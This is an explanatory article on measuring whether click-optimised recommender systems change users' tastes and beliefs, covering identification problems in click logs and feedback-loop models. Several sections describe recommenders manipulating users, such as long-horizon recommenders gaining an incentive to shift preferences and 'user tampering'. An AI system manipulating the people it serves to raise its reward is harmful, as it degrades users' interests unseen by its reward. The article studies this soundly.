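# Measuring how click-optimising recommenders change what users want and believe over time

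## What does it mean for a recommender to change its users?

A recommender system, or recommender, is the software that picks and orders the items each person sees on an online service, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the stories in a news app. Many services tune their recommenders for engagement, which is measured by things such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. *Better Feeds* (2025), by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, explains that services funded by advertising earn more revenue when more users spend more time on them.

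What people read and watch affects their tastes and opinions. A recommender that chooses what millions of people see may therefore change what they later want and believe, whether or not anyone designed it to. The size of this effect is hard to measure because the most readily available evidence is a log of clicks, and several different events can produce the same pattern of clicks.

### How a recommender works

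A large platform may hold billions of items, so the recommender narrows them down in stages. Moehring and colleagues describe four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses little computation to find items that might interest the user. Ranking gives each candidate a score, and re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary aims such as variety.

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use for ranking posts on LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members. LinkedIn logs each impression (each time a member is shown a post) and what the member did. A model trained on these logs predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions on a new post, such as lingering on it past a set time, liking it or sharing it. The system combines these predictions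 into one weighted score and sorts the posts by it. LinkedIn trains the model again every day on the newest interactions.

This daily retraining creates a feedback loop. Yesterday's model chose the posts a member saw today, the member reacted only to those posts, and the reactions become training data for tomorrow's model. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that small distortions can compound in such a loop. They also point out that a missing click is ambiguous, because the user may never have seen the item.

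Many recommenders store what they have inferred about a user as a short list of numbers, called the user's profile. In matrix factorisation, a classic method that still shapes current designs, user $u$ has a profile $p_u$ of typically 20 to 100 numbers, and each item $i$ has a list $q_i$ of the same length. The predicted score, $s(u,i) = p_u^\top q_i$, is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. One number in the profile might track a leaning towards comedy over drama, though the method finds these dimensions automatically and nobody labels them.

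A recommender's profile of a user is an estimate, and it can change while the person stays the same. Technical writing often fails to distinguish the profile from the person. *Planning over Matrix-Factorization MDPs for Candidate Generation* (2026), for instance, states that every recommendation affects both the user's immediate choice and what the user will value next. In its model, however, the second effect is a change in the list of numbers representing the user. The algorithm recalculates these numbers after each choice, whether or not the person's own preferences have changed.

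### Rewards, near and far

The reward is the number that training pushes up, and in the simplest case it depends only on clicks. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested an algorithm for the news box on Yahoo's front page, giving it a reward of 1 when a reader clicked on the article and 0 otherwise. An article's expected reward was therefore its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. On a log of more than 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that used no information about the reader.

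Current systems use rewards that include more than clicks. LinkedIn's includes lingering and commenting, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey answers alongside likes and watch time. A reward made only of clicks is a simplification, but a useful one, because these systems still mostly score users' responses to items.

Recommenders also differ in how far ahead they optimise. A myopic recommender maximises only the expected response to the current recommendation, $\mathbb{E}[r_t]$. A long-horizon recommender maximises the expected sum of responses over the next $H$ recommendations, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\right]$.

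*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example of how accounting for users who leave can change which recommendation is best. Users come in two equally common types, the recommender does not know which type it is facing, and a user leaves after the first disappointing recommendation. Category A pleases one type 95% of the time and the other 10%. Category B pleases both types about 80% of the time. A recommender that considers only the next recommendation would choose B, since A pleases users only 52.5% of the time on average. But always showing A produces about 9.55 successful recommendations per user, against roughly 4.0 for B, because the users who like A stay much longer.

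Nobody's tastes change in this example. The gain comes entirely from which users stay, so a recommender can plan ahead without changing its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that any recommender will have some influence on preferences, even a myopic one that optimises only for the short term, but that long-horizon training adds an incentive to shift them.

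The usual technique for long horizons is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. De Pasquale and colleagues judge that its use in recommenders remains largely experimental. Developers can also extend an ordinary ranking model beyond the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest kept such a model and added a reward for what users do later in the same session, such as saving or downloading images, with later actions counting for less. The period this reward covers is still much shorter than a year.

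### What platforms measure

Over the long run, platforms usually want retention, meaning that users keep coming back. Wang and colleagues define it as a reward of 1 if the user returns and is active within a set window after a recommendation, and 0 if not. Retention is a poor training signal because the outcome is known late, it is hard to credit to any one recommendation, and large shifts are rare. Among people who used Pinterest on at most one day in each of two weeks, only about 4% used it on three or more days in each of the following two weeks.

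So platforms use proxy metrics, which are easy to measure early and stand in for the outcome that matters. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop discussion of this practice among 26 attendees from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Its example problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily active users six months later.

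The seven days of data come from an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a service and compares them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would explain is an effect of the version. Sigerson and colleagues say a typical test lasts three days to three months. To measure slower effects, some platforms keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older version for months or even years while everyone else gets the updates.

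In LinkedIn's A/B test of its new ranking model, members spent 2.10% more time and gave 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares. Those are changes in behaviour, meaning what people observably do. The results don't show whether any member had come to value different posts, because the new model may simply have found posts that better suited what members already valued.

### First-order and second-order change

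Suppose a news app uses a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Over some months, readers go from clicking on 10% of the alarming stories they are shown, about crime, disasters or disease, to clicking on 15%. Does this mean the readers have changed?

De Pasquale and colleagues write the relation between a recommender and its user as a pair of equations, which make the question exact:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y^r_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, y^r_t).$$

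Here $x_t$ is the user's internal state at time $t$, $y^r_t$ is what the recommender shows, and $y_t$ is what the user does. The first equation allows the items shown to change the user's state, and the second makes the user's behaviour depend on both that state and the items.

A first-order change is a change in behaviour $y$ that comes from different items $y^r$ while the person's preferences and beliefs stay fixed. Suppose that readers open 20% of alarming stories about their own town and 5% of alarming stories from elsewhere. At first, a third of the alarming stories on the app are local, so readers open 10% of alarming stories overall. The recommender then raises the local share to two thirds because local stories get more clicks. The overall rate rises to 15%, though every reader is as interested in each kind of story as before.

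A second-order change is a change in preferences or beliefs, the part of $x$ that produces the behaviour. If the local share stays at one third but months of alarming news raise readers' appetite for it by half, they open 30% of the local stories and 7.5% of the rest. The overall rate is again 15%.

Second-order change comes in two kinds. The first is a change in preferences, meaning how much a user values different kinds of content. In the model that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, a user's preferences are a list of numbers $u_t$, and the user values an item with features $x_t$ at $u_t^\top x_t$ ($x$ now stands for the item). The formula looks like the one for the predicted score, but $u_t$ belongs to the person and nobody can observe it, whereas the platform stores the profile $p_u$ on its servers.

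A belief is what a user takes to be true, about the world or about what an item will offer. A reader of the news app might come to think that crime in her town is rising, or that the app's alarming headlines usually lead to something worth knowing. Either belief could make her click more, even if she cares no more about safety and enjoys alarming stories no more than before. The difference matters in practice because accurate crime figures might correct the first belief, and a run of empty articles the second, but neither would necessarily change a taste for alarming stories. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens. This is convenient for theory, but it doesn't specify which part has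 changed.

Philosophers use "second-order desire" to mean a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that she did not want cigarettes. A second-order change, in the sense used here, is different, because a reader whose taste for alarming news has grown has undergone one even if she has never thought about her tastes.

### Changes that nobody scores

An unrewarded change is an effect on users that the training signal does not measure. In the news app, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, regardless of who clicks or why. If a reader used to open 15 of every 100 stories, nearly all about science, and now opens 15 of every 100, nearly all about crime, her contribution to the reward is the same as before. In the extreme case, Carroll and colleagues write, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed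 engaged.

Optimising clicks over a longer horizon does not fix this by itself. As Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024, each click in the long-horizon sum comes from the user as she is when she clicks. Once her tastes have shifted, her later clicks reflect the new tastes, and the total does not include what she would earlier have thought of the shift.

An unrewarded change in a user can be harmless or even good. If a reader learns to enjoy long investigative reports, for example, the reward doesn't count that change either. Unrewarded changes can still affect later reward, since a changed reader may click more or less.

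### What an evaluator would need to know

Someone who has only the two figures, 10% and 15%, cannot say whether the news app's readers have changed. To say so, an evaluator would need answers to at least these questions:

- Which alarming stories did the app show at the start and at the end, to whom, and how high on the page? The stories themselves may also have altered, because more alarming things happened or because editors learned which headlines the ranking favours.
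- Are the same people in both figures? If half the readers click at 15% and half at 5%, the average is 10%. If the second half gives up on the app, the average becomes 15% without a change in anyone.
- Would the same readers respond differently to the same stories? *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a comparison of this type for preferences that nobody can observe directly: compare people's choices in a fixed decision context.
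- What would these readers have clicked on if they had spent those months with a different recommender, or with none? Tastes also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the app.
- If something in the readers did move, was it how much they value alarming stories, what they believe about the world, or what they expect to find behind a headline?
- Does the difference persist when the readers go back to the older version of the app, and for how long?

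Even if a recommender has changed its users, clicks cannot show whether the change was bad. *Constructive Alignment* treats preference change as natural, and as a concern only when it is large or rapid and comes mainly from the system, especially if it leaves the person worse off.

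## Why can beliefs and desires not be read off clicks?

What a reader clicks on depends on how much she values different stories, what she believes about them, which stories the app offers, and the rule she uses to choose among them. The log records only the stories offered and the clicks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a reader's preferences or beliefs have changed must infer this from the log, but many combinations of preferences, beliefs and choice rules lead to exactly the same clicks.

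Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem. Data identify a quantity if each possible value of it would produce a different pattern of data. Collecting more clicks reduces uncertainty about a reader's click rate, but an evaluator who knows that rate exactly may still not know which beliefs and desires produced it.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. Alice and Bob are university students who have just joined a media platform. The platform recommends the same three articles about student politics to both, and each of them clicks on all three. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their click histories are identical, so the recommender makes the same forecast for both, but Alice is more likely than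 Bob to click on a later article about federal politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a hidden variable, $\theta$, to represent what the recommender's log does not record. This variable affects what the user does next, and recommendations may change it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the recommender's records would easily remove it. Their $\theta$ does not separate wants from beliefs, because they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

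Showing the two students the article on federal politics would help us tell them apart, because it covers politics but has no friend on the cover. Showing them more articles on student politics with friends on the cover would not help, however many we used. More clicks help only if they come from situations in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

### Beliefs and values

Suppose a reader opens a story when her estimate of the probability that it will be useful, $\mu$, times the value to her of a useful story, $v$, exceeds the cost of her time, $c$:

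$$\mu v > c.$$

Suppose one reader thinks that 20% of the app's crime stories are useful and values a useful one at 5, while another thinks that half are useful and values a useful one at 2. Both expect the same value from a story, since $0.2 \times 5 = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. If the expected value needed for a click is 0.8, both click, and if it is 1.2, neither does. Their clicks on such stories therefore can't show which reader holds which beliefs and desires, however many stories the app shows them.

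A change in clicks also doesn't reveal whether a belief or a preference has changed. Suppose the first reader's product rises from 1 to 1.5, and she starts opening stories that she used to scroll past. The log would look the same whether she now thinks 30% of crime stories are useful, which is a change in belief, or now values a useful one at 7.5, which is a change in preference.

Economists have long had this trouble with choice data. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, who differ in what they want and in what they expect the responder to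 do. For a sum of $100, the offers are:

| What the proposer wants | Expects acceptance to rise from 50% for an offer of nothing to certain at an even split | Expects it to rise from 0% to certain at an even split | Expects it to rise from 0% to certain only at an offer of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| The largest product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness | $50 | $50 | $67 |

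Four of the six proposers offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money. An experimenter who sees a $50 offer knows that the proposer's wants and expectations together produced it, but can't tell what either one is.

A wrong guess about beliefs can also lead to a badly wrong conclusion about preferences. Manski had shown this earlier for decisions about schooling. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much education will raise their earnings, but a researcher assumes they take it into account. The researcher may then conclude from their choices that they do not care about earnings at all.

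The two readers of crime stories are an example of a general result in *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021). Someone who is unsure which of two states of the world holds gives probability $\mu$ to state 1. An option is worth $v_1$ to her in state 1 and $v_0$ in state 0, so its expected value is $\mu v_1 + (1-\mu)v_0$. If we replace $\mu$ with any other probability $\mu'$ strictly between 0 and 1, and multiply every $v_1$ by $\mu/\mu'$ and every $v_0$ by $(1-\mu)/(1-\mu')$, each option keeps the same expected value, so she makes the same choices. Her behaviour therefore fits any belief short of certainty, provided the values can differ between states.

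Researchers usually assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever happens, so that her willingness to bet reveals her beliefs. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives a case where this assumption is hard to accept. Someone offers a woman bets on whether her husband will recover from an illness, to learn how likely she thinks it is. Money may be worth more or less to her if he recovers. If it is worth twice as much, and she thinks recovery is as likely as not, she will bet like a person who values money equally in both cases and puts the chance of recovery at two thirds.

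If two accounts of a reader's beliefs and values predict the same clicks, a platform that only wants to predict clicks has little reason to tell them apart. Training on clicks doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a model that has the reader's beliefs and values wrong loses no accuracy as long as their product is right. But *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that people often want to know beliefs for other purposes. For instance, an economist who asks whether Democrats and Republicans hold different beliefs about who will win an election may be testing whether people believe what suits them, and has no interest in how they would bet. Similarly, an evaluator who asks whether a news app has changed its readers needs to know what they believe, not just what they will click.

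### The rule of choice

So far the rule by which people choose has been known. In practice the evaluator has to assume one. A common assumption is the logit model, in which a user with preferences $u$ chooses an item with features $x$ from the items on offer with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{\exp(b\, x\cdot u)}{\sum_{y}\exp(b\, y\cdot u)}.$$

The sum runs over all the items on offer. The number $b$ sets how closely choices follow preferences. At $b = 0$ the user picks at random, and at a very large $b$ she almost always picks the item she values most.

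Only the product of $b$ and $u$ enters the formula, so doubling $b$ and halving $u$ changes no prediction. A reader picks one story over another 73% of the time if she values it at 1 more and $b$ is 1, or if she values it at 0.5 more and $b$ is 2. If the figure later rises to 88%, her preference may have doubled in strength, or she may have become twice as consistent in acting on the same preference, perhaps because clearer headlines made the stories easier to tell apart.

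Both accounts so far agree on which story the reader prefers and differ only in how strongly she prefers it. But the formula is also unchanged if $b$ and $u$ both switch sign, so a reader who usually picks what she likes produces the same log as a reader with exactly opposite tastes who usually picks what she dislikes. The second reader is implausible, and models exclude her by requiring $b$ to be positive, but this is the modeller's assumption and cannot be inferred from any log.

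*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine what they value. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. (This reward is unrelated to the one that trains a recommender.) The resulting behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$. Every possible $R$ therefore fits, even if an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and has nothing more to learn from watching them.

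A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't help. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits must already contain the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function yields $\pi$. So no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn $\pi$ into one of these absurd accounts:

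- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
- The person hates exactly what they do and always picks the worst option.

All of these explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify many biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a realistic account from one that reverses both every value and the planner's treatment of values, because adding the two reversals takes almost no code.

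The argument has two weaknesses. It depends on choosing a programming language in which these operations are short, and its claim that a realistic account is more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative reasons. One might also object that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They argue that nobody could learn these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone. On this view, preferences can be inferred, but part of the answer always comes from the assumptions.

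### Impulse and considered choice

Real people sometimes keep choosing things they would rather not have. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away.

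In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item there is a probability $m$ that the item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness". There is also a probability $s$ after each item that the considered self still has something to gain from continuing. While it does, each item is worth $v$ on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Every item also costs $w$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items in a session is

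$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-s} + \frac{m}{1-m},$$

and the considered self's expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-w}{1-s} - \frac{m\,w}{1-m}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the considered self wants, and the second covers the part in which only impulse keeps the user there. If $v = 4$, $w = 1$, $s = 0.8$ and $m = 0.5$, an average session lasts 6 items and is worth 14 to the user. With the two probabilities swapped, so that $s = 0.5$ and $m = 0.8$, an average session still lasts 6 items but is worth only 2. Swapping $s$ and $m$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so even an unlimited record of session lengths could not show which of the two users the platform has.

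A platform that makes its content more moreish will see engagement rise for a while. With $s = 0.5$ and the other numbers as before, raising $m$ from 0 to 6/7 lengthens the average session from 2 items to 8, while the user's gain falls from 6 to 0. If $m$ goes any higher, the considered self stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is what happens when heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. They assume a platform that wants only to make users happy and treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

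Neither self's preferences change in this model. Sessions get longer because the content is different, so this is a first-order change, even though the user is worse off. An evaluator who took growing use as a sign that users had come to want the content more would therefore be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption of the type Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. Many readers would agree with that assumption, but it could not have been inferred from session lengths.

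The log is also incomplete because it shows what the platform offered but not what else the user could have done. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. A log of either occasion alone would misrepresent how much this viewer wanted to see the film.

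### Averages over changing groups

A click rate is usually an average over many readers, so it can also change when no individual reader's behaviour does. The news app's rate can rise from 10% to 15% because the half of its readers who click at 5% leave and the half who click at 15% stay.

The overall click rate can rise even if nobody leaves. Suppose both halves of the audience start out seeing equally many stories, with one half clicking on 5% of them and the other on 15%. If the first half then opens the app a third as often, it accounts for a quarter of the stories seen, and the overall rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Kasirzadeh and Evans, following earlier work, distinguish two ways an audience can shift to a recommender's advantage: the service can attract more people who are easy to recommend for, or existing users can change.

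An evaluator can mostly resolve this ambiguity, unlike those in the sections above, by following the same accounts over time and seeing that each one's click rate is still 5% or 15%. But some of the ambiguity can remain within a single account. If a reader's click rate is 5% on her morning commute and 15% in the evening, and she then starts working from home, her average will rise without any change in her tastes.

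### What assumptions and varied data can recover

Clicks can still carry some information about preferences and beliefs. With the right assumption, or data from the right variety of situations, an evaluator can recover part of what is missing. It matters which part is recovered and how much the result depends on the assumption being true.

Choices can reveal people's preferences if the evaluator assumes that their beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. In the crime-story example, the evaluator would find out how many of the stories really are useful and use that figure for $\mu$. Manski considers the assumption implausible in most settings, because ordinary people forming expectations face the same difficulties as the economists who study them, and economists often disagree. The assumption is especially unsuitable for testing whether a recommender has given people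 false beliefs, because it rules out false beliefs.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that preferences and expectations can sometimes both be recovered from choices without assuming that expectations are rational. They model people making a series of choices over time, use how often people choose each option in each situation, and apply the method to women's decisions about paid work. The method can separate the two because expectations and preferences affect the pattern of choices differently in these models, whereas in the example of the two readers only the product of belief and value affected choices. The result depends on the models describing those effects correctly.

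An observer who assumes a rule for how people choose can use their behaviour to recover a ranking of their options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an observer can infer under several standard rules. If people follow a version of the logit rule that accounts for later consequences, their behaviour reveals enough about their preferences to rank every possible course of action in that setting. The observer can use the wrong value of $b$ and still get this ranking right, but Skalse and Abate proved that any other error in the rule can make the ranking wrong. Under the weaker assumption that people take the best action more often than any other, an observer can infer only which actions are best, but can do so even with the wrong exact rule. The impulsive user in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues can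 violate even this weaker assumption, because what she does most often may not be best for her.

Models that forecast how users' preferences will shift also assume a rule for how users choose, which Carroll and colleagues call "almost a necessity". They note that a wrong rule can sometimes be detected because it predicts choices worse than other rules do. This check cannot distinguish between rules that predict equally well, such as two logit rules with different $b$ and $u$ but the same product $bu$.

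People click more on items near the top of a page, so a click reflects both the item and its position. Many ranking models add a number for the item's relevance to a number for its position and convert the sum into a probability of a click. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that if each item always appears in the same position, even unlimited clicks can't separate the two numbers. Raising the relevance of the top item and lowering the effect of the top position by the same amount leaves every click probability unchanged. If the platform sometimes shows the same item in two positions, the item's relevance is the same in both, so any difference in clicks comes from the position. Not every item has to move, as long as the moves connect every position to every other, directly or through other positions. Similar items shown in different positions can also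 separate the two effects approximately.

A recommender that reliably puts the best items at the top rarely swaps items between positions, so its log can be huge and still have little of the variation an evaluator needs. Even ideal swaps only show which items interest people more than others. An evaluator still can't tell whether people have become more interested in everything or are paying more attention to every position.

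Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that without restrictions on the model, one cannot tell from a log which of a user's preferences are stable and which vary with her situation, an ambiguity that "no amount of data removes". They partly resolve it by restricting how circumstances can depend on known facts about the user and how they can affect preferences, and by requiring those facts to vary enough between users. Their method beat 13 others on all twelve measures of ranking quality, across three datasets, but better predictions do not prove that the restrictions are true. The theory also assumes that the process turning circumstances into preferences stays the same after training, which would exclude many second-order changes.

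Adding a different type of data is another option. Anwar and colleagues suppose that each item has an "enrichment" value $e$, which is what the user gets out of it, and a "temptation" value $a$, which is its immediate appeal. Choices follow one weighted average of the two, and ratings given afterwards follow another:

$$\text{choice score} = \lambda_C e + (1-\lambda_C)a, \qquad \text{rating score} = \lambda_F e + (1-\lambda_F)a.$$

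The key assumption is that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$, because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. If the weights and scores are known, the choices and ratings give two equations that an evaluator can solve for the two unknowns. If the weights were equal, the ratings would add no information to the choices, however many ratings there were.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some ways to learn what users want without asking them. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a sign of moreish content, which is hard to stop consuming. Another sign is many users leaving after a suggested break, since the break gives them a chance to act on their considered preferences. The researchers add that these conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of how a break affects people, which cannot be learned from the data alone.

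Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, collected something similar by asking members of MovieLens, a film-rating site, what they expected of films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, then compared 551 of these expectations with the ratings that members later gave. The expectations correlated at 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. So people knew things about their own reactions that their past ratings did not contain. However, the trained recommenders were about as good at ranking a single member's films. Expectations are also hard to collect, since members ignored 98.8% of the prompts.

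An evaluator who only wants to know whether something has changed can make weaker assumptions, because the other quantities must stay constant but need not be known. In the logit example, if $b$ has not changed, a rise from 73% to 88% means that the preference has doubled in strength, whatever the value of $b$. Similarly, if the crime-story reader's belief has not changed, a rise of half in the product means that the value has also risen by half. But months on a news app could easily change several of these quantities at once. Readers learn which headlines lead to empty articles, and they get quicker at spotting what they like. If they had learned that the app's crime stories were more useful than they first thought, an evaluator who assumed fixed beliefs would report a growing taste for crime stories.

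## How can click optimisation change users if nothing rewards the change?

A recommender can change its users in at least three ways even though its reward ignores the change. A myopic recommender, which optimises for only the next response, can shift people's tastes as a side effect of what it shows them. A company can also keep whichever version of its recommender gets the most clicks, and that version may get some of those clicks because it has changed people. Finally, a long-horizon recommender can learn to change people in ways that make them click more later.

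A user could end up with the same new tastes in all three cases. The cases differ in whether anything in the recommender's training or testing favours the change, and therefore in what would prevent it.

### Side effects of myopic training

Suppose reading alarming news makes people want slightly more of it. A myopic recommender shows a reader an alarming story because she will probably click. After reading it, she clicks on more such stories, so the next round of training raises the recommender's estimate of her interest, and it shows her more of them. Her tastes have changed even though training only improved the prediction of her next click.

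A loop like this may settle down. Suppose readers would open 10% of alarming stories if the model forecast a rate of 0%, and each three-percentage-point rise in the forecast raises the real rate by one point, because a higher forecast means more exposure. A model trained on the original data forecasts 10%, and using it raises the real rate to 13.3%. The next model forecasts 13.3%, which raises the rate to 14.4%. The one after that raises it to 14.8%, and the process settles at 15%, where the forecast matches the real rate and retraining changes nothing.

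*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of predictions that influence what they predict. By one of its main theorems, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply curved the training loss is. In the example above, retraining settles as long as each extra point in the forecast adds less than one point to the real rate.

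A stable model makes the best predictions for the data that results from its own use, but another model might predict more accurately if it were used instead and judged on the data that resulted. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason, and notes that they can perform very badly when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that a recommender hasn't changed its users. In the example, the forecasts became perfect while the readers' click rate rose by half.

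Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop that never settles. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, so an item with features $q$ gets the score $s = p_t^\top q$, where $p_t$ is the user's profile at time $t$. The recommender predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and it shows high-scoring items more often. The user's real probability of liking the item is

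$$\pi_t(q) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\, a(s)\, r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s\, e^{-s^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed, $K \approx 2.33$ is a constant, and $a(s)$ is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The added term has the same sign as the score. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and an item scores 1, the recommender predicts a 73% chance that the user will like it, but the real chance is 85%. If the item scores $-1$, the recommender predicts 27%, but the real chance is 15%.

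Training then adjusts the profile to reduce the error. Because the user's reaction is always a little stronger than predicted, the adjustment always goes the same way. On average it is

$$p_{t+1} = \Big(I + \sum_q c_{t,q}\, q q^\top\Big)\, p_t, \qquad c_{t,q} > 0,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a profile unchanged. As long as the items vary along every dimension of the profile, this update makes any profile longer unless it consists entirely of zeros. The all-zero profile, which represents a user with no preferences, is the only fixed point, and the slightest preference starts a movement away from it. So there is no stable fixed point. The movement slows down, however. By the time the recommender predicts 85% in the example, the real chance is only about 86%.

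Kalimeris and colleagues describe the condition on the items as mild, and a large catalogue would normally meet it. The assumption about users is much stronger, because it ties a person's real tastes to the recommender's current score at every moment and for every item, including items she has never seen, so that her tastes always stay ahead of the estimate. If her tastes stopped growing at some point, the estimate could catch up and the loop could settle. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how wide a range of user behaviour their result covers.

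They also ran simulations with artificial items and with real film and song ratings. Scores moved towards the extremes, and the recommender increasingly showed items that resembled the user's initial profile. In one simulation, items of a rare type made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. Users who initially leaned towards these items saw more and more of them, however rare they were.

Facebook then tested a remedy on its video recommender. It selected users for whom borderline nudity made up, on average, more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. For 37,000 of them, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 and compared them with 37,000 others for three weeks. The treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The researchers conclude that echo chambers can give users a bad experience. But, as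 with LinkedIn's A/B test, a rise in interactions does not show whether anyone's tastes had changed.

Repeated exposure can also reduce users' enjoyment of a style. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) summarises a model from Knight's article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, in which enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls. Engagement with a song may therefore reflect how much of that style listeners have heard, rather than how good the song is. Low engagement, for example, may mean only that listeners need to hear more of the style.

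Knight describes two ways a platform can go wrong. It may account for the effects of familiarity but judge new music over weeks or months, when a taste for it takes years to develop. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality, without accounting for how its own past recommendations made the music familiar. In the second case, its forecasts can become very accurate as long as it keeps recommending in the same way. For instance, it correctly predicts that listeners will tire of a style, because it keeps playing that style too often.

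*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated runs. The platform that treated familiarity as quality eventually stopped trying anything new. It could end up switching between a good item, which it played until listeners were sick of it, and a poor one, which it played just often enough to confirm that it was poor. Moderate errors in its predictions made listeners better off, because they heard familiar music less often and unfamiliar music more often. Larger errors made them worse off again.

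The model uses no data on real listeners. Knight's examples, such as the weak box office for superhero films in 2025, fit the theory but could have other causes. Still, the model shows that a recommender's predicted effect on users depends heavily on the assumed psychology. Under Kalimeris and colleagues' assumptions, a recommender strengthens existing tastes without end, while under Knight's it can exhaust them and prevent new ones from forming.

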